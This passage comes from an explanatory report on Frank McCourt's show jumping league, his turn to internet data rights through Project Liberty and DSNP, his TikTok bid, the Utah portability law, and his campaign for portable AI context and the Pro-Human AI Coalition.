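Supporters have hung banners against him in the stadium this season, and they have also noticed his other assets. FootMarseille reported in October that he was trying to sell a mansion in Boca Raton, Florida, for the equivalent of €112 million, and that Forbes put his fortune at €1.5 billion.

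### The marathon and show jumping

McCourt kept one Los Angeles sports business when he sold the Dodgers, the Los Angeles Marathon. He had bought the rights to operate the race in 2008, and he moved its start to Dodger Stadium and its finish to the coast. The new course drew a record field in 2010. In 2019 he announced that he would donate the race and its parent company, Conqur Endurance, to the McCourt Foundation, a Boston charity for neurological health that his cousin Brian McCourt oversees.

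In 2014, McCourt bought half of the Global Champions Tour, an international show jumping series. Its founder, Jan Tops, bought him out in March 2022. Four years later, McCourt launched his own series, the Premier Jumping League. He said that many top riders had been forced to choose between their sport and a sustainable career, according to City AM's *Marseille owners back $300m prize equestrian Premier Jumping League*.

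The league will have 16 teams, each with five salaried riders, and will hold 14 events in North America, Europe and the Middle East. McCourt Global has guaranteed $300 million in prize money over the first three seasons, or $100 million a season, according to the league's press release, which Horse Times published as *PJL Announces Landmark $50M First Team Acquisition by McCarthy Jumping Team*. But Horse & Hound's *PJL format and prize money confirmed as series gets FEI approval* puts the prize money at just over $1 million per event, or about $15 million a season. The rest would have to come from prizes for the season's standings or some other payment.

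McCourt also plans to raise outside money by selling teams. Jason McCarthy, who runs a trading firm and races cars, bought the first for $50 million in the summer of 2026. Five more sales at that price would match the whole prize guarantee.

The FEI, the sport's world governing body, approved the league's rules and format at the start of July 2026. The first season is due to begin in April 2027. Equnews' *14 locations for 300,000,000 dollar PJL unofficially revealed* gives an unofficial calendar in which the season opens in Las Vegas and ends in Doha in November, but the FEI still had to approve the dates.

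### The Super League article

In April 2021, twelve of Europe's richest football clubs announced a Super League in which the founders would have permanent places however badly they played. Marseille was not among them. McCourt attacked the plan in the French newspaper Le Monde and compared it to the technology industry, where he also saw power concentrating out of public view. He wrote that institutions like football clubs should not exist only to funnel money and influence to "a monopolistic private few", and that they were part of a larger system that affected the public good.

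McCourt had an obvious stake, since a league of the richest clubs would have drawn money and attention away from clubs like his. He had also profited from a closed league, Major League Baseball, which has no relegation and whose owners vote on who may join them. Still, the article shows that he was already applying the same argument to football and the internet two months before he announced Project Liberty in June 2021.

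## When and why did he turn to the internet and data rights?

McCourt traces his interest in the internet to 2010 and 2011, when Dodgers fans attacked him online during his divorce. He approved the first technical work on what became Project Liberty in December 2019 and announced the project in June 2021. At first he described it as a defense of democracy and capitalism, and he cited the attacks as a motive only later. He has since pledged $500 million, bid for TikTok, supported a data law in Utah and extended his argument to AI.

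### From the Dodgers to Project Liberty

McCourt told a conference in October 2025 that he had responded to the attacks by talking to policymakers about how social media works and what it rewards. After founding the policy school at Georgetown in 2013, he decided the problem also needed new technology. This account comes from notes by the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman, another speaker at the conference (Zuckerman, in *Frank McCourt on the value of personal data at Govern or be Governed*).

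By 2021 McCourt had already invested in tech companies that he hoped would change how people interact online, and he called Project Liberty his third attempt to fix social media, according to The National's *Why is a real estate billionaire spending $100m*.

Around 2019 he also started a civic project called Unfinished, though INET, an economics institute, dates its launch to 2020. It began by asking people around the world which question they most wanted answered. McCourt told Serwer and Croll, in *Big tech doesn't like billionaire Frank McCourt's plan to fix the internet*, that the responses kept returning to technology. He remembered a group of Bronx high school students who asked on a huge placard whether tech was "our undoing."

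McCourt said in WBUR's *A Boston billionaire says we need a new internet* that he "green lit" the technical work in December 2019. He hired Braxton Woodham, a former chief technology officer of the ticket website Fandango, to lead it. Woodham had been considering a similar idea and had assumed that he and McCourt were only daydreaming.

Project Liberty's *Our Story* gives 2019 as the founding year, while earlier announcements counted from the public launch on June 21, 2021. The 2019 date is fair if it refers to the start of the technical work, though that work began in the last weeks of the year and was not made public for another 18 months. In November 2022, McCourt announced that he would step down as chief executive of McCourt Global and spend 90 percent of his working time on the project, according to Chow's *Why The Billionaire Frank McCourt is Stepping Down as CEO*.

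### His reasons

In PBS's *Frank McCourt* (2021), an October 2021 interview on Firing Line, host Margaret Hoover asked McCourt why he had moved from property and sports to technology. He said he was worried about democracy and capitalism, both for society's sake and "from a selfish point of view," and recalled his mother asking her children what they were going to do about the problems they discussed at dinner. He did not mention his divorce in the interview.

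By March 2024 he was telling a more personal story. He said he had expected attention as the divorcing owner of a famous team, but not the vitriol, and that social media had become "a weapon of character assassination" against which he had no defense (Confino (2024), in *What billionaire Frank McCourt saw online changed his life*). At the 2025 conference he compared the experience to fighting a house fire with a garden hose while thousands of people poured gasoline on it. He also talked about how different raising his four younger children has been from raising his four older ones.

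These explanations can all be true. McCourt had an obvious reason to leave his divorce out of the launch of a public campaign, and in March 2024 he had a new book to promote, which a personal story helps to sell. His 2021 remark about a third attempt also suggests he was thinking about social media well before 2019. But if the attacks had already shown him the problem in 2011, it is odd that he needed to ask strangers in 2019 what worried them. The attacks probably gave him a grievance, and the political divisions of the following decade led him to act on it. The attacks were also only part of his trouble in Los Angeles. Much of the most damaging information about him came from court papers and Major League Baseball, and would have reached the news however social media was designed.

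### Pledges and profit

McCourt's commitment has grown since the launch, though not in a straight line:

| Date | Amount | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | $100 million | Launch pledge, with $75 million for a research institute and $25 million for DSNP |
| October 2021 | $250 million | Hoover's figure, which McCourt did not dispute |
| November 2022 | $150 million | Money "already committed," according to Chow |
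| January 2024 | $500 million | McCourt's commitment to nonprofit and commercial work |

The first row comes from the launch announcement by Project Liberty (2021) and the last from Project Liberty (2024). The figure fell between 2021 and 2022, so these totals probably count different things. They are also pledges, not records of what he has spent. WBUR described the $500 million both as money he had put in and as money he was willing to put in.

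Some of the recipients are publicly known. Georgetown and Sciences Po in Paris were the founding partners of the McCourt Institute, now the Project Liberty Institute, and Stanford joined in June 2023, according to Stanford Report's *Stanford Joins International Initiative to Strengthen Democracy and Foster Responsible Technology* (2023). That October, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2023), McCourt and Project Liberty agreed to support a new social media lab at Harvard. They also funded work on online harms by Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked the company's internal research.

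The $500 million is only partly philanthropy. When Hoover asked whether altruism or profit drove the project, McCourt answered "definitely both" and said the project could not last or catch up with the big technology companies unless it made money. DSNP itself is free for anyone to use, so the profit would have to come from products built on it. In 2021 the project was also developing a digital token to reward developers and early users.

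Project Liberty (2026) has since separated its nonprofit and commercial sides more clearly. The institute is an independent nonprofit, while Project Liberty Labs is a business that plans to sell AI products. Labs' chief executive is Joe Riley, McCourt Global's chief financial and operating officer, who now also chairs Marseille's supervisory board. An unknown share of the $500 million is therefore an investment that could pay McCourt back, unlike his gifts to Georgetown.

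### How a user would change apps

Facebook keeps its own record of who its users' friends are, called a social graph. Anyone who leaves has to find those friends again elsewhere, which is a good reason to stay. The Decentralized Social Networking Protocol (DSNP) is a set of shared rules for keeping the social graph outside any one company's app. McCourt compares it to HTTPS, the rules that let any browser open any website. The graph is stored on Frequency, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly). McCourt's technology company Amplica Labs designed DSNP and was the first technical contributor to Frequency, according to McCourt Global's *Our Impact*.

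For a user, it would work like this:

1. She joins an app that uses DSNP and gets an online identity that belongs to her and not to the app.
2. When she connects with a friend, the app adds the connection to the shared record.
3. To change apps, she signs in to another DSNP app with the same identity and lets it use her connections.
4. The new app reads the record and rebuilds her list of friends.

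If every app drew on the same social graph, none could keep users just because their friends were there, so apps would have to compete on service. But this works only between apps that have adopted DSNP, and a company whose app everyone's friends already use has little reason to adopt it. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, McCourt wrote to him, Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and the board to offer them the protocol, but got no reply.

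Independent researchers have raised other problems. Divya Siddarth, an economist then at Microsoft Research, liked the idea of starting with a protocol but told Chow that "individual data ownership doesn't make any sense" because it doesn't let people manage data together. Every connection in a social graph, for example, involves two people, and it isn't clear which of them should decide who sees it. Her colleague Glen Weyl welcomed McCourt's money but said some of the technical problems could be solved only by experimenting with real users.

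The National pointed out that people banned from one app for abuse could take their audience to a more permissive one. McCourt and Woodham replied that people would behave better if their posts were tied to them forever. McCourt also told Hoover that blockchain would get rid of bots and false identities because each user would "only be able to be one person." That overstates what a blockchain does. It can show that the same account made two posts, but proving that a person owns the account, and owns only one, takes a separate identity check with its own privacy risks.

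### Who uses it

Project Liberty's first large partner was MeWe, a social network with about 20 million users. In 2022 MeWe announced that it would move to DSNP within two years. Users began moving in 2023, and McCourt put their number at nearly a million by June 2024 and 14 million by October 2025. In January 2026 Project Liberty reported "securing data for more than 16 million users on Frequency."

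Those 16 million users have data on Frequency, but the total doesn't show how many are active. Many are probably MeWe members whose network switched to new underlying technology, rather than people who left Facebook for something better. The best test of DSNP would be how many people have used it to change apps and keep their connections, which the published totals do not measure.

McCourt said in 2025 that with 14 million users there was "no question it can scale," though he acknowledged that the number was small for the internet. It was about 0.4 percent of the 3.5 billion social media users Hoover had cited four years earlier. In November 2022, McCourt had predicted that most social media users would be on a decentralized network within three years. Martina Larkin, then Project Liberty's chief executive, predicted it would happen within five years, by late 2027.

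### The book and the TikTok bid

McCourt took the campaign to a wider audience in March 2024 with *Our Biggest Fight*, a book he wrote with Michael Casey, then chief content officer of the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk. They argue that people's data is part of who they are, and that companies should have to accept users' terms instead of the other way around. Users could then sell advertisers access to their data. McCourt told Confino that nobody would accept free stamps for life from a company that wanted to read their mail and put cameras in every room.

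He has since said that giving people ownership of their data "could be the largest redistribution of wealth in history, without taxes." But Meta's advertising revenue in 2023 was $131.9 billion, or about $44 for each of its roughly three billion users. Americans are worth several times the average to advertisers, but most people in the world would get little even if Meta handed over everything it earned. The case for ownership is stronger as a way to give people control over their data than as a way to raise their income.

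In April 2024 Congress told ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's US business or face a ban. McCourt saw a way to get 170 million users at once. He put together what he called a "people's bid," in which TikTok's users would own part of the company and the app would run on Project Liberty's technology. The backers included World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, psychologist Jonathan Haidt and investor Kevin O'Leary, according to an MIT Technology Review biography of McCourt. McCourt says they raised $20 billion.

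The bid left out TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses each person's next video. China restricts the export of such technology, so ByteDance might not have been free to sell it, and McCourt wanted to rebuild the app on different technology anyway. Leaving out the algorithm made the bid simpler but riskier, because it is a large part of what people like about TikTok, and many of its 170 million users might have left.

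McCourt did not get TikTok's US business. In January 2026 a joint venture led by Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX took it over, with ByteDance keeping just under 20 percent. A few months earlier, McCourt had said that the Trump administration's plan did not comply with the law, and that TikTok had always been an opportunity and not the goal. He took the $20 billion as a sign that people were excited by his vision. It is weaker evidence of that than he suggested, because the investors would have got a share of one of the most popular apps in the world whatever they thought of DSNP.

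### Telephone numbers and the Utah law

McCourt often compares the social graph to a telephone number. People once had to give up their number when they changed phone companies, but now they can keep it. In his conversation with Confino, he called this the big innovation of RCN, a company his brother David started in 1993.

In the US, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required every local phone company to let departing customers keep their numbers. In *Telephone Number Portability* (1996), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, ordered the companies to begin in the 100 largest metropolitan areas by October 1997 and finish there by the end of 1998. A phone number used to point to a particular switch, the equipment that connects calls, and each switch belonged to one company. The order describes how the new technology came from AT&T, which proposed giving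 every switch its own number. When someone dialed a customer who had changed companies, the caller's phone company would look up the new switch in a shared database and send the call there.

Several states had chosen AT&T's method by the time of the order. RCN was not among the ten companies that set up New York's trials, and neither RCN nor C-TEC, the phone and cable company it controlled, is on the FCC's list of commenters. The two companies may have worked through a trade group, but there is no sign that RCN invented number portability. McCourt and Casey themselves credited the 1996 act in *How to Regain Control Over Your Data*, an opinion article for The Information.

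The account McCourt gave in 2025 fits the evidence better. He said people had been reluctant to sign up with RCN because they could not keep their phone numbers. Other newcomers had the same trouble. In a Gallup survey that the phone company MCI gave the FCC, 80 percent of residential customers said they were unlikely to switch if it meant changing their phone number. Another firm said about 85 percent of its sales conversations ended when customers learned they would have to change numbers.

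McCourt also said he had helped build RCN. Dinger's *RCN Corporation* credits McCourt's brother David and the construction company Peter Kiewit Sons, and does not mention Frank. RCN offered phone, cable and internet service in one package, but it took on too much debt and went bankrupt in 2004. Letting customers keep their phone numbers when they switched companies was therefore not enough to make a new competitor succeed.

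The telephone comparison is still good, but it supports regulation more than McCourt has usually admitted. DSNP resembles the phone companies' shared database, but Congress made the companies use that database, and nobody has made Facebook use DSNP. Yet McCourt said at the 2021 launch that the problems of social media "can't be regulated away," and in 2024 that he did not believe the government could "regulate us out of this mess." On Firing Line he praised the 1996 act for removing obstacles to innovation, although it also forced the established companies to open their networks to rivals.

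He always saw some role for law. He told Hoover that regulation could buy time for new technology, and told Confino that he would need the government's help to get people's old data back from the companies that hold it. In March 2025 Utah's governor signed the Digital Choice Act, which Project Liberty counts among its successes that year. The act requires social media companies to let people in Utah move their data, including their social graph, to a competing service, and to connect with such services through open protocols. As signed, it gave the companies until July 2026 to comply. The act is much closer to Congress's requirement that phone companies let customers keep their numbers when they switch carriers than anything DSNP could do alone, though one state has far less power over Meta than Congress had over the phone companies.

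### AI context

McCourt now applies the same argument to AI. At the 2025 conference he said that "AI context" will be to AI what the social graph was to social media. He means the personal information that people share with a model, such as their plans, their health or how they like to work. He thinks users should own this information and be able to take it from one company's model to another's.

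He also expects people to rely less on apps and more on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for them. In February 2026 he discussed agents that would act as fiduciaries, required to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer does for a client (GZERO Media's *Can we rebuild the Internet for democracy?*). He believes this shift offers a short chance to redesign the internet before new habits set in, and that the big companies are moving fast because they know it.

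AI context is in one respect an easier problem than the social graph, because a person's context is useful in a new model on the first day, even if nobody else moves. A list of friends is of little use on an app where none of them can be reached, so a new social network needs many users before it is worth joining. But AI context may be more sensitive than a list of friends, and gathering it in one portable record would make a leak worse.

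Zuckerman agreed with McCourt about context but objected that AI is "far more centralizing than social media." A small team can build a social app, and a shared social graph might help it find users. Few companies can afford the computing power to train a leading AI model. McCourt's plan deals with who holds the data, so letting people carry their context between those companies would not increase their number. It could still make them compete harder for users and help smaller rivals get started.

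McCourt has since joined a broader campaign on AI through the Project Liberty Institute, which signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. One of its principles is that AI systems in fields such as medicine and law must meet the same professional obligations as people. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, announced the declaration with labor unions, faith groups and conservative media figures (Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*).

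More than 50 organizations started the Pro-Human AI Coalition on September 15, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). McCourt and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute are co-founders. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, encourage demand for better AI products and design an alternative set of AI systems. These plans go well beyond portable data. Tomicah Tillemann is the coalition's chief executive, and Lara Galinsky is its executive director. Project Liberty had put them in charge of its institute and its partner network in January.
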